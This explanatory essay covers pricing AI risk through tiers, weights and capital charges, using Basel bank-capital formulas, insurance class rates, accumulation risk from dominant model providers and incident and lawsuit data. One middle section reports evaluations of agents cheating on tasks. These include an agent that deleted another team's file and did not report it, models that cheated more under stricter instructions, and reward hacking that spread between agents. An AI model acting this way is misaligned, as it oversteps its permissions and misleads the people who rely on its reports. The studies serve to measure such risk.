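# Setting risk tiers and risk multipliers for different uses of AI

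## What risk tiers, weights and multipliers are

Risk tiers, risk weights and risk multipliers are ways of recording that some uses of AI can do more damage than others. A use is a specific application in a specific setting, such as screening loan applicants for a bank. A domain is a group of related uses, such as consumer lending. Suppose a bank has one AI system that screens loan applicants and another that answers customers' queries about opening hours and lost cards. Most people would call the loan screener riskier, but the practical question is whether to count it as two, ten or a hundred times as risky.

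A regulator needs the answer to decide which systems to audit. An insurer that covers the bank against claims needs it to set a price, and the developer that supplies both systems needs it to decide where its limited safety staff should spend their time. None of them can look the number up, because the loss records that would normally provide it hardly exist.

A risk tier is a category of uses that all carry the same obligations or the same charge. If a regulator puts loan screening and exam marking in a "high" tier and demands a yearly audit of everything in it, both systems get the audit, even if one is several times as harmful as the other. Insurers sort customers in a similar way. Utah's law on insurance rates defines rating tiers as a plan for putting risks with common loss characteristics into broad groups.

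A risk weight is a number that shows how much one unit of activity in a use counts relative to a reference use. If the reference is answering one customer query, with a weight of 1, and screening one loan application has a weight of 10, then 1,000 screened applications count as much as 10,000 answered queries. Assigning a weight of 10 is a stronger claim than saying "loan screening is in the high tier", and it needs more evidence because someone has to justify choosing 10 rather than 5.

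A multiplier is a number that scales a base charge or estimate, either to account for a feature of the risk or to add a margin for error. For example, an insurer's base charge for an AI loan screener might be €1,000 a year. If a human checks every refusal, the insurer might apply a multiplier of 0.8 and charge €800. If its estimate rests on only a handful of claims, it might add a margin for error by applying a second multiplier of 1.5, and charge €1,200.

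Real price lists combine these devices. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for trainee actuaries, describes an invented home insurer with a base rate of $500 and four tiers of customer, whose multipliers run from 0.80 for the safest tier to 1.45 for the riskiest. The base rate applies to a customer whose multipliers all equal 1.00, who need not be the average customer. Insurers sometimes choose the base for marketing reasons, because buyers prefer a discount from a high base to a surcharge on a low one, even when the final price is the same. The reference use of AI can be chosen just as freely, because only the ratio between uses matters. A tenfold difference between loan screening and customer queries can be presented as a surcharge on loan screening or as a 90% discount on customer queries.

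### Exposure, frequency, severity and loss

Any such ratio depends on what one counts. Exposure is the measured amount of activity that can produce losses, such as miles driven, tasks completed or revenue. Frequency is how often losses occur per unit of exposure, and severity is how large each loss is. Expected loss per unit of exposure is frequency times average severity. In Werner and Modlin's example, 2,000,000 units of exposure produce 100,000 claims, a frequency of 5%. The claims cost $300 million in total, an average of $3,000 each, so the expected loss is 5% of $3,000, or $150 per unit.

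Here is the same calculation for the bank's two AI systems, with invented figures:

| | Customer queries | Loan screening |
|---|---|---|
| Losses per 1,000 tasks | 1 | 2 |
| Average loss | €20 | €500 |
| Expected loss per task | €0.02 | €1.00 |
| Developer's revenue per task | €0.10 | €2.00 |
| Expected loss per euro of revenue | €0.20 | €0.50 |

Loan screening is fifty times as risky per task but two and a half times as risky per euro of revenue, so a weight is meaningful only with its unit of exposure. Applying the weight of 50 to revenue by mistake would overcharge the loan screener by a factor of twenty.

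The choice of unit depends partly on what can be counted. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Ratemaking* (2001), another actuarial textbook, says that an exposure unit should track the potential for loss as closely as possible, but that the insurer must also be able to determine it. In its example, which is insurance for manufacturers against injuries from their products, the best unit might be the number of products now in use, but that number is generally impossible to find out. AI developers probably face a similar problem. The number of consequential decisions that a model takes part in would be a good unit, but a developer that sells access to a general-purpose model may see only the volume of text and the amount billed.

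Expected loss also doesn't show how large the rare losses could be. Suppose two uses of AI each cost €1 million a year on average. One produces many small errors and costs close to €1 million every year, while the other costs nothing in 999 years out of a thousand and €1 billion in the remaining year. Their tail losses, meaning the losses reached or exceeded only in rare bad outcomes, differ by a factor of about a thousand at the one-in-a-thousand level. An insurer can use the expected loss to set a fair premium, but it also needs a rough estimate of the tail loss to know whether it would survive the bad year.

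### The arithmetic of bank capital

Banks supply the best-known example of risk weights in law. A bank must hold capital, mostly its shareholders' money, which can absorb losses before the bank fails to repay its depositors. The basic rule multiplies three numbers:

capital requirement = exposure × risk weight × 8%

A €100 home loan with a risk weight of 50% therefore needs 100 × 0.5 × 0.08 = €4 of capital, while a €100 loan to an ordinary company, with a weight of 100%, needs €8. The weights determine how much capital one asset needs relative to another, and the 8% sets the overall level of protection. A regulator could raise the 8% to 16% without changing the relative treatment of any assets. Arguments about AI often confuse relative weights with the overall level of protection, but people can agree that loan screening should have ten times the weight of customer queries and still disagree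 about how much safety either needs.

The weights for these loans go back to the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988). The Committee used only five main weights (0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%) and conceded that assigning them involved "broad-brush judgements". It gave home loans 50% because they had a very low record of loss in most countries. It gave short-term claims on any bank, in any country, 20% to keep the interbank lending market efficient and liquid, and state-owned companies 100% partly so that they would have no advantage over private competitors. A weight can therefore reflect a policy aim as well as an estimate of loss, and nobody can tell from the number alone how much each contributed.

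The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, the current rule text, keeps the 8% minimum, although banks now also hold buffers above it. Some weights have become much higher. If a bank holds a securitisation (a bundle of loans resold as securities) and cannot use any of the approved methods to assess it, the weight is 1,250%. At 8%, that means €100 of capital for every €100 of exposure, enough to cover a total loss.

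The Basel Committee, named after the Swiss city where it sits, agrees standards that national authorities then put into their own rules. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries founded it at the end of 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed, and it now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions. Its 1988 accord is known as Basel I. *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (Basel Committee, 2005) describes how Basel II, of June 2004, let banks that met certain conditions use their own internal measures of credit risk as inputs to the capital calculation. Basel III followed the financial crisis of 2007–09. Its first package, in December 2010, required more and better capital, and its last, in 2017, limited how far banks' own models could lower their requirements. The Committee's timetable applied the 2017 package from January 2023, but some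 jurisdictions delayed it, according to the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that in July 2026 the package was still a proposal in the United States, among a set of changes that would lower required bank capital on net.

### Class rates in insurance

An insurance class rate is the price per unit of exposure that an insurer charges everyone who shares a given set of characteristics. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, defines class rating in roughly this way. The rate fits the average member of the class, and *Individual Risk Rating* (Sherwood, 2001) explains how insurers then adjust it for a particular member's own experience.

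Dividing one class rate by another gives a risk weight. In Werner and Modlin's example for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees for injuries on the job, a retirement home pays $0.49 per $100 of payroll for clerical staff and $3.99 for health-care staff. So a dollar of health-care payroll counts about eight times as much as a dollar of clerical payroll.

The body that collects workers' compensation figures for most US states recognises more than 400 classes of work, while Basel I has five risk weights. The difference is partly because the Basel Committee wanted its framework to be as simple as possible. It is also partly because setting 400 rates requires data on a large number of claims, and US insurers must submit detailed statistics on theirs. A scheme with 400 separate weights for AI uses would at present be mostly guesswork, though one with five might be defensible.

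### What a weight can decide

For AI, a weight or tier could settle several different things:

- what the law demands of a firm, as with the tiers of the EU AI Act;
- what premium an insurer charges a firm that builds or uses the system;
- how much capital a developer must hold;
- how deeply a laboratory reviews a system internally, for instance how many days of testing it gets and who has to approve its release.

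These do not all require the same precision. A legal tier requires only a judgement about which side of a line a use falls on. A laboratory dividing up its reviewers' time can do much of this with only a ranking. An insurer has to set a premium as an amount of money, so it needs the expected loss itself as well as the ratio between uses.

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that insurers can steer AI development through risk-based premiums, conditions for cover and exclusions. They point to owners of commercial buildings who put on new roofs to negotiate better rates, and to cyber insurers who cut premiums for good security or turn away firms with poor security. A roof is easier to assess than an AI system, because an inspector can see it and insurers know a good deal about what storms do to bad roofs. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that many AI systems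 are so opaque that their weaknesses are very hard to assess. An insurer that cannot tell a safer system from a riskier one has no basis for a discount.

Peter Chatwell, a former investment-bank trader who now works on explainable AI, proposed in a forum post that AI laboratories hold capital reserves in proportion to the risk of misalignment, meaning that their models act against human intentions. His illustrative scale, which is not based on loss data, sets the reserve as a share of revenue from tokens, the small units of text by which laboratories bill their customers. A specialised system with formally verified limits on its output would need 1–3%, a general model that had passed outside testing 5–10%, and a highly capable autonomous system whose reasoning nobody can verify 20–35% or more. On €1 billion of revenue, that is €10–30 million in the bottom tier and €200–350 million in the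 top tier. The risk weight on a euro of revenue is therefore about 7 to 35 times as high in the top tier as in the bottom one.

Chatwell's tiers depend mostly on the model, not the use. The same unverified model would carry the same reserve per euro whether it was screening loan applicants or drafting birthday greetings. In a reply to a reader, Chatwell floated a variant in which the companies that use AI bear the charge instead of the laboratories. Weights by use would work much better in that version, because a bank knows what it uses a model for.

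The reader's objection was more basic. Banks hold capital because they pose direct financial risks, whereas people who worry about misalignment mostly worry about extinction and lost livelihoods. Chatwell agreed that the non-financial harms matter more, and defended capital rules as "probably the only stick" that policymakers have. This concession weakens the proposal considerably. A bank takes the loss when a borrower defaults, and its €4 is there to cover it. But if a model wrongly refuses a loan applicant, the applicant takes the loss, and the laboratory pays only if a court or a contract requires it to. No reserve would make good a catastrophe of the kind the reader had in mind. The proposal would still give laboratories a reason to pay for verification, because unverified capability would cost them money every year.

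### Why banking and insurance are the natural comparisons

Both trades have long had to price risks they could not yet measure. Werner and Modlin note that the maker of most goods knows what they cost before selling them, while an insurer learns the cost of a policy only afterwards. The insurer can project the cost of an established product from past claims, but for a new product the actuary has to search the company's records for something related or find outside data.

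Bank regulators were in the same position in 1988 with guarantees, credit commitments and derivatives, which did not appear on banks' balance sheets as loans did. The Basel Committee admitted that there was "only limited experience in assessing the risks" of some of these activities, but included them anyway by converting each into an equivalent amount of ordinary lending. A guarantee that stood in for a loan counted at 100% of its face value, a bond guaranteeing that a contractor would finish a job at 50%, and a short-term trade credit backed by the goods in transit at 20%. A €100 trade credit for an ordinary company therefore counted as a €20 loan and needed €1.60 of capital. These round numbers rest largely on how closely each instrument resembled a loan. Anyone who sets a first weight for an AI use will have to reason in much the same way and should expect to revise the result, as the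 Basel Committee had done by 1995, when it added to its table of factors for derivatives.

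## What a risk weight measures, and when weights can be added up

An insurer's class rate reflects expected loss, while a bank's risk weight reflects the gap between expected loss and tail loss. The Basel Committee regards expected losses as an ordinary cost of lending, which banks cover through interest and provisions, so capital only has to absorb the additional losses in a bad year.

Neither number includes harm to other people that never leads to a claim, such as the loss to a loan applicant who is wrongly refused and never sues. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for an AI insurance market, says that AI firms need cover for their own losses and for their liability when a system harms someone "who then sues".

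Here are three uses of AI with invented figures, each for a million tasks a year:

| | Writing marketing copy | Paying suppliers' invoices | Screening job applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in an average year | €300,000 | €100,000 | €50,000 |
| Claims in a one-in-a-thousand year | €1 million | €60 million | €5 million |
| Harm that nobody claims for, in an average year | €10,000 | €20,000 | €2 million |

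The marketing tool often infringes copyright, and each case is cheap to settle. The invoice agent hardly ever fails, but one exploitable flaw could lead hundreds of companies to pay fraudsters in the same week. The screening tool wrongly rejects 2,000 applicants a year. Each loses about €1,000, and most never find out.

An insurer setting premiums would give marketing copy the highest weight, six times that of applicant screening. A supervisor worried about the insurer's solvency would give the highest weight to invoices, and a regulator concerned with discrimination would give it to screening. Each ranking would be correct for the quantity that party cares about. The bottom row is the hardest to fill in because somebody has to decide what a fair hearing is worth in euros, but leaving it out in effect prices that harm at zero.

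### Use, model, deployment or firm

The table assumes that a use carries the same risk whichever model does the work. A good check on this assumption is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It runs 20 models through the same 25 scenarios, and each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

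The cheating rates ran from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a factor of almost eighty. Suppose that half of an insurer's customers in some use ran Astra, half ran Flash, and losses were proportional to cheating. The average rate would be 31.8%. If the insurer set its price by use alone, Astra's users would pay about forty times what they cost to insure, and Flash's users would pay about half. Astra's users would then leave, and the remaining customers would cost the insurer about twice what they paid.

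Losses probably don't rise in proportion to cheating. Deleting a colleague's file may waste an afternoon, while a faked safety check could do far more harm. The average over 25 scenarios also doesn't show whether the models differ equally in every kind of work. The cheating rates themselves may be too low. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, treats the rates in its own study as lower bounds because the automated monitor that checks the agents' records can miss instances. The true ratio of losses could therefore be much smaller than eighty, but a weight based on use alone would be right only if the ratio were close to one.

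A weight for each developer wouldn't solve the problem, because models from the same company differ too. Gray Swan measured 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8% for Flash.

A separate weight for each model would still miss the effect of how a firm sets the model up. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set, which listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four of the models cheated more under stricter instructions. This is a problem for multiplying a use weight by a model factor and a safeguard factor, because the same safeguard can lower the risk with one model and raise it with another.

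It therefore seems best to attach weights to deployments, where a deployment is one model doing one job with particular instructions, permissions and human checks. Trout and colleagues would price insurance roughly this way, starting from performance tests and usage data, then adjusting for the system's specifications, its safeguards and the sector it works in. They would also have insurers ask about the firm's governance, which affects all of its deployments. But a deployment changes whenever the provider updates the model or someone edits the instructions, so its weight may be wrong within months. A weight assigned by use will last longer. It makes sense as a first estimate for a regulator who can't inspect every deployment, provided that evidence about the model and the safeguards can change it substantially.

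### When fixed weights give the right total

When weights measure expected losses, multiplying each deployment's weight by its exposure and adding the results always gives the correct total. If one deployment costs €1 million in an average year and another costs €2 million, together they cost €3 million in an average year, however closely their failures are linked. Average harm that nobody claims for can be added in the same way.

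Tail losses, however, can't always be added up. Two deployments that each lose €10 million in a one-in-a-thousand year will lose a combined €20 million in such a year if they always fail together, but usually much less if they fail independently. The right amount of capital for one of them therefore depends on the firm's other risks, which a fixed weight can't reflect.

In *A Risk-Factor Model Foundation for Ratings-Based Bank Capital Rules* (2002), Michael Gordy, then an economist at the US Federal Reserve, proved that fixed weights give the right total only if no single exposure is more than a tiny share of the portfolio and a single common factor drives all the correlation between exposures. The Basel Committee drew on the paper's 2003 journal version for the Basel II formula.

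The argument starts from the common factor, which for a bank is the state of the economy. In Gordy's example, the economy is bad with probability 1/4, neutral with probability 1/2 and good with probability 1/4. A borrower defaults with probability 2%, 1% or 0.4% in these three states, which averages 1.1%. Given the state of the economy, borrowers default independently of one another. If a bank has a very large number of small loans, individual differences average out, and almost exactly 2% of the loans default in the bad state. The bank's loss in that state is then the sum of each loan's expected loss in that state. Each expected loss depends only on the loan itself, so it can be a fixed charge on that loan.

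Weights can no longer be added up when losses depend on a second common factor. Gordy imagines a bank that lends only in the United States merging with another bank. If the other bank also lends only in the United States, the merged bank needs the sum of the two capital requirements. If the other bank lends in Europe, the merged bank needs less than the sum, because the two economies don't always turn down together. The capital charge on an American loan then depends on how many European loans the bank holds.

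### The Basel formula

The Basel II formula applies this reasoning with a normal distribution for the common factor. Leaving out an adjustment for the length of the loan, it is:

K = LGD × [ N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD ]

- K is the capital required per unit of exposure.
- PD, the probability of default, is the chance that the borrower fails within a year, averaged over good and bad years.
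- LGD, the loss given default, is the share of the exposure that the bank loses if the borrower fails.
- R is the correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and states how strongly each borrower's fortunes follow the common factor.
- N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, variance 1) is at most x.
- G is the inverse of N, so G(0.999) is about 3.09.

Banks can supply some of these inputs themselves, while the regulator fixes R and the 0.999. At 0.999, losses should exceed capital only once in a thousand years. The Basel Committee chose such a high level partly to protect against errors in the banks' estimates.

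Suppose the failure rate is 1%, the loss on failure is total and the correlation is 0.2. We can picture a borrower's financial health as a standard normal variable, with the borrower failing if it drops below G(0.01), which is −2.326. Adding √0.2 × 3.090, or 1.382, raises that threshold to −0.944, to reflect a common shock so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse. Dividing by √0.8 gives −1.056, and N(−1.056) is 14.6%, the share of borrowers who fail in that year. Subtracting the 1% that the bank already covers as expected loss leaves K at 13.6%.

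Only the correlation changes in the following table:

| Correlation (R) | Failures in a one-in-a-thousand year | Capital (K) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0 |
| 0.04 (Basel's value for revolving consumer credit) | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 0.15 (Basel's value for home loans) | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.20 | 14.6% | 13.6% |
| 0.50 | 42.1% | 41.1% |

The expected loss is 1% in every row, but the capital requirement ranges from zero to 41% of the exposure. With zero correlation and a huge number of small loans, 1% fail every year, so the lender needs no capital for unusually bad years. An AI use that rarely fails, but fails everywhere at once, can therefore deserve a far higher capital weight than one that fails often but independently. Anyone setting capital weights for AI needs to estimate the correlation, R, as much as the failure rate.

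R was hard to estimate even for loans. For companies, the Basel Committee estimated it at 12% to 24% from supervisors' records of defaults over time. For consumer loans, the Committee looked for correlations that would roughly reproduce the data it had, which were partly large banks' own capital figures and partly loss histories. Nobody has comparable records for AI deployments.

The formula also understates risk at very high correlations. For a failure with a 1 in 2,000 chance each year, K rises from 1.6% at a correlation of 0.2 to about 13% at 0.9, then falls to 1.5% at 0.99 and to zero at 1. With perfect correlation, everything fails together once in 2,000 years, which is too rare to affect a standard based only on the one-in-a-thousand year. Gordy discusses an alternative called expected shortfall, which is roughly the average loss over all the years beyond the cut-off. It looks like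 the better target for AI because it includes such disasters, and fixed weights can reproduce it under the same two conditions.

Some regulators may care most about the losses that a firm's capital fails to cover, because someone else has to bear them, usually the deposit insurer in the case of a bank. Gordy shows that a rule designed to hold these uncovered losses to a fixed average can't be split into fixed weights, even when both conditions hold. The error isn't severe. In Gordy's examples, adding up fixed charges results in about 3% too much capital for a mix of two similar grades of loan and about 16% too much for a mix of very different ones.

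### Three providers

AI deployments fall far short of both of Gordy's conditions. Trout and colleagues report that three providers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms build their products, account for over 80% of deployments. A defect in one provider's model could therefore cause losses for thousands of firms at once, which insurers call accumulation risk.

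An insurer with 10,000 small AI clients may still fail the condition that no exposure be large, because many of those clients can depend on the same provider. Gordy notes that a cause specific to one group of exposures can be ignored only if the whole group is a trivial share of the total. Here the three largest groups average more than a quarter of the market each. A standard measure of concentration is the effective number of separate exposures, which is the reciprocal of the sum of the groups' squared shares. If three providers have 80% of the insurer's clients between them, the effective number is below five. This assumes the extreme case, in which a provider's failure hits every one of its clients. In practice clients run different versions, some can switch providers, and many defects would matter only in certain uses. Market share shows how far a shared failure could reach, but not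 how often one will happen.

The condition that there be only one common factor also fails, because each provider is a separate source of shared failures. Suppose insurer A has 1,000 clients who all build on provider X, while insurer B has 500 clients on X and 500 on provider Y. Each provider has an independent chance of 1 in 500 a year of a defect that costs every client €1 million. Both insurers have an expected loss of €2 million a year. In a one-in-a-thousand year, however, A loses €1 billion and B loses €500 million, because X and Y will almost never fail in the same year. The right charge per client is therefore €1 million for A and €500,000 for B, so no fixed charge is right for both.

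Failures may also spread from one agent to another. Gordy's common factor does not capture this, because his model treats borrowers' defaults as independent once the state of the economy is known. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see one another's work, in which one agent's cheating helped to cause others to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others. Labelling the cheat as rejected did not stop most agents from copying it. How much this matters to an insurer depends on whether agents at different firms see each other's work. Within one firm that runs a large team of agents, a thousand tasks may be much closer to one exposure than to a thousand.

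*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar view from the insurers' side. It uses insurers' public statements to compare 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concludes that dependence on a few foundation models is the clearest new obstacle to insuring AI. It cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who argued that insurers may be able to absorb a very large loss at one client but can't readily price a provider's mistake that hits many clients at once.

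### A weight plus a charge for shared dependence

One good objection is that bank regulators use fixed weights even though the conditions fail for banks too. Gordy calls the assumption of a single factor "empirically untenable" but still accepts fixed weights as a "second-best" solution. The Basel Committee wanted a loan's capital charge to be independent of the rest of the portfolio because anything else would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. It set the formula for well-diversified banks and left supervisors to deal with those that were not. Gordy adds that managers would resist a system in which a loan became unprofitable overnight because another department had changed its lending.

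Having no weights amounts to giving every use a weight of 1. Approximate additive weights are clearly better than equal weights for ranking uses of AI, dividing up reviewers' time or setting the expected-loss part of a premium. The case for adding weights is much weaker when the sum is supposed to be enough money to survive a bad year. A large bank's portfolio is close to Gordy's ideal in at least one respect, because it has so many borrowers, but an AI insurer's portfolio may not be close in any respect.

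A sensible compromise would keep the simple weights and add a separate charge for shared dependence. Banking has two partial models for this. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* (2019) multiplies the correlation by 1.25 for loans to financial firms that are unregulated or have at least $100 billion in assets. In the worked example, that raises R from 0.2 to 0.25 and K from 13.6% to about 17.4%, an increase in capital of more than a quarter. A regulator could do the same for AI deployments that depend on a dominant provider. The charge would remain additive and therefore easy to run, but it would still treat insurers A and B alike.

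Gordy proposes an add-on for the whole portfolio to cover large single exposures. The shortfall from ignoring them is roughly inversely proportional to the number of exposures. For 200 equal loans to A-rated companies, the true requirement is about double what fixed weights give. In a test portfolio of 600 very unequal loans, the add-on came within a few hundredths of a percentage point of the true requirement. Gordy and Marrone (2010) extended the method to a much wider class of credit models. However, the approximation relies on there being many exposures, and an effective count below five is far outside the range Gordy tested. Gordy also found no similarly simple correction for more than one common factor.

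For AI it may be easier to skip the correlations and charge for the scenario directly:

total requirement = sum of (weight × exposure) + largest loss from the failure of any one provider

The weights would then cover only the losses that deployments don't share. To find the second term, an insurer would group its clients by provider, estimate what a serious defect would cost each client, and take the largest total for any one provider. Insurer A would hold €1 billion for this term and insurer B €500 million, which matches the one-in-a-thousand losses in the example. The rule would still leave out losses from a cause that affected two providers at once, such as a fault in a cloud service that both rent. Someone would also have to judge how serious a defect to plan for, with little data to go on for now.

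Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers track exposure to frontier AI across their portfolios, model catastrophe scenarios and add a loading to premiums for accumulation risk. They also suggest that insurers exclude losses from provider failures while those losses remain uninsurable. An exclusion protects the insurer but leaves the loss with the client, who is probably less able to bear it. The insurer would also need good technical logs to prove that the provider's model, and not the client's own software, was at fault.

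Charges on individual insurers can't deal with concentration across the whole market. If every insurer splits its clients evenly among the same three providers, each will look reasonably diversified, but a defect at one provider will still hit all of them in the same week. So it makes sense that Trout and colleagues also want a body such as the Council of Lloyd's, which oversees the London insurance market, to add up exposure to frontier AI across all its insurers.

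## The loss record for AI uses

The examples so far have used invented losses because the real record is limited in four ways. Most uses of AI have few recorded losses. Large losses are even rarer, so there is almost no data for estimating the tail of the loss distribution. Exposure usually goes unmeasured, so nobody can tell whether ten failures came from a thousand tasks or a billion. And AI systems change so quickly that a loss from two years ago may involve a model that is no longer in use.

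The loss record will gain more losses over time, including large ones, but its oldest entries will keep going out of date. Exposure figures will still be missing unless someone collects them.

### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI reportedly caused or contributed to harm. Its entries come mostly from news stories and voluntary submissions. The front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, has shown incident 1697, in which a California police officer used licence-plate cameras to track a woman and her romantic partners. The harm came from the officer's misuse of the system and has no obvious monetary value.

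The AI Incident Database (2026) recorded 148 new incidents in May, June and July 2026. It placed five of them in a group that covers job-applicant scoring, AI-assisted layoffs, price-setting and rents. Five cases are too few to show which of these uses is the riskiest.

The counts also depend on where and when the editors look. The AI Incident Database's previous batch included several apparent deepfake adverts from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. One of the Croatian cases dated from 2023, so the total for that year was still rising in 2026.

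Other trackers add less independent evidence than you might expect from their number. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's entries by type of risk and severity. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a separate monitor based on news events, which an AI classifier sorts into incidents, hazards and other classes. The classifier labelled a story about funding for AI-enabled weapons a hazard because no harm had yet occurred. Both systems rely on what journalists choose to cover, and journalists rarely report harms such as a wrongly refused loan.

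PPC Land's *Most AI harm comes from software, not robots, 1,400 incidents show* reports the software company Paligo's breakdown of 1,406 database entries. Social media platforms appear in 19% of the incidents that implicate a specific system, more than any other category, and Facebook alone appears in 4%. But Facebook has billions of users, so its risk per use could be tiny. Risk weights based on these shares would mostly reflect how widely each system is used.

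The databases are more useful for showing how harm happens. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, 2025) analysed 499 public incidents and found that most arose from how people used the system but harmed someone other than the user. This supports attaching risk weights to deployments instead of models. It also suggests that many victims have no contract with the firm at fault, which makes it harder for them to bring a claim.

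### Lawsuits and insurance claims

A lawsuit at least has a named victim, a named defendant and an alleged harm. *Visible to the Court* (2026) examines 559 opinions involving AI from US federal courts between 2006 and 2026. General medical AI, autonomous vehicles and chatbots each account for less than 5% of them, or fewer than 28 opinions. The mix of harms in these opinions also differs from the mix in the incident databases, probably in part because cases that settle early seldom produce an opinion.

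*Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) covers a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that only deploy AI rarely appear. Neither deepfakes nor copyright suits help much with weighting risk by use. Copyright suits against developers mostly concern how a model was trained, which is the same whether the model later screens loans or writes greeting cards. Most deepfakes come from people whom no insurer would knowingly cover.

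Even counts of AI lawsuits differ between sources. Trout and colleagues cite a count of some 800 suits by US consumers in 2025 alone. Their own analysis uses George Washington University's database of AI litigation. After they removed duplicates and kept only suits about generative or frontier AI, 173 remained for 2023 to 2025 combined. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) cites an estimate by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that US generative-AI suits grew by 978% from 2021 to 2025. The starting number must have been very small, since ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022.

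Loss amounts are harder to find than counts. Air Canada had to pay US$482 plus legal costs after its chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds, according to *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026). Reuters' *Growing AI liability risks outpace policyholders' ability to address them* (2025) reports a median of $4 million for settled AI lawsuits, a figure from the insurance start-up Testudo. Few people go to court over $482, so the median is a poor guide to the typical AI failure. Some other published amounts aren't losses. PPC Land's article mentions a $439,000 report with fabricated citations that Deloitte delivered to the Australian government, but that amount is the value of the report, and the harm could have been much smaller or larger.

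Insurers' claims files record what was paid, but they are not the best source on AI losses because they often don't show that AI was involved. Allianz Commercial, which insures large companies, explained the problem in November 2026. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, yet AI doesn't make the top 20 in claims data. Many AI losses are claimed under cyber insurance, product liability or directors' and officers' cover, which pays when someone sues a company's managers. Most insurers have no system for tracking AI's role, and their clients may not know of it either, because employees use public AI tools without approval.

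Allianz sorts AI losses into four types:

- Direct losses come from an AI system's own mistake. In one case, a truck crash victim claims that a driver-assist system missed a vehicle in its blind spot.
- AI-related losses come from legal or governance problems around AI. The main example is "AI washing", where investors sue a company for exaggerating what its AI can do.
- AI-accelerated losses come from crimes that AI makes easier. The engineering firm Arup lost £20 million in 2024 after a deepfake video call fooled an employee.
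- AI-dependency losses come from relying on AI that stops working. After an outage, a large retailer's warehouses had to switch to paper and picked the wrong products.

Only the direct and dependency losses depend much on what the insured company uses AI for. No weight on Arup's own AI systems would have predicted its loss, because the fraudsters used their own AI. An AI-washing suit depends on what executives told investors. So even an insurer that labelled every AI claim correctly would have to separate out the direct and dependency losses before calculating weights by use. Allianz is building a framework that tracks AI claims by cause, which should make this possible.

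A single large case can also make the average loss far higher in one year than in another. Allianz thinks that a case like the truck crash or an AI-washing suit could cost the insurance industry about $100 million, roughly 200,000 times the refund that Air Canada paid.

Better reporting is the usual remedy. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a US government incident database modelled on aviation's reporting system. CSIS expects this to supply the missing data on both frequency and severity. It could greatly improve the data on severity, but measuring frequency would also require firms to report how much they use AI, and for what.

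### Incidents per unit of usage

Trout and colleagues tried to find the missing denominator in public data. Their model was the road-safety figure of deaths per mile driven. They built an index of incidents and an index of usage, scaled most of the component series to equal 1 in 2023, and averaged the series in each index. The incident index has four components:

| Series | What it counts | Main biases |
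|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public incidents involving generative or frontier AI | Follows media attention; misses failures that have become routine |
| OpenAI's disclosures | Notices under EU law, moderation actions, reports of child exploitation | Rises with investment in detection; includes harms prevented |
| Anthropic's disclosures | Banned accounts, reports of child exploitation | The same, with almost no data for 2023 |
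| Lawsuits | Suits over generative or frontier AI | Mostly American; follows lawyers' interest as well as harm |

The usage index combines Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, daily messages to ChatGPT, the tokens that AI providers process, and companies' spending on access to models. Spending counts twice to balance the consumer measures.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. The ratio of incidents to usage had fallen to 0.196, a drop of just over 80% in two years. Leaving out any one series gives a ratio between 0.11 and 0.31. Leaving out two still gives a fall in 35 of 36 combinations. The exception omits both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, which leaves only the companies' disclosures, whose figures for 2023 are patchy.

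These checks show that the result doesn't depend on one series, but they can't detect a bias that several series share. The most worrying such bias would be a decline in the share of failures that become public. Trout and colleagues suspect growing underreporting to the AI Incident Database, and note that companies have reputational reasons to keep failures quiet. If the share of failures made public fell by four-fifths between 2023 and 2025, the true failure rate didn't improve.

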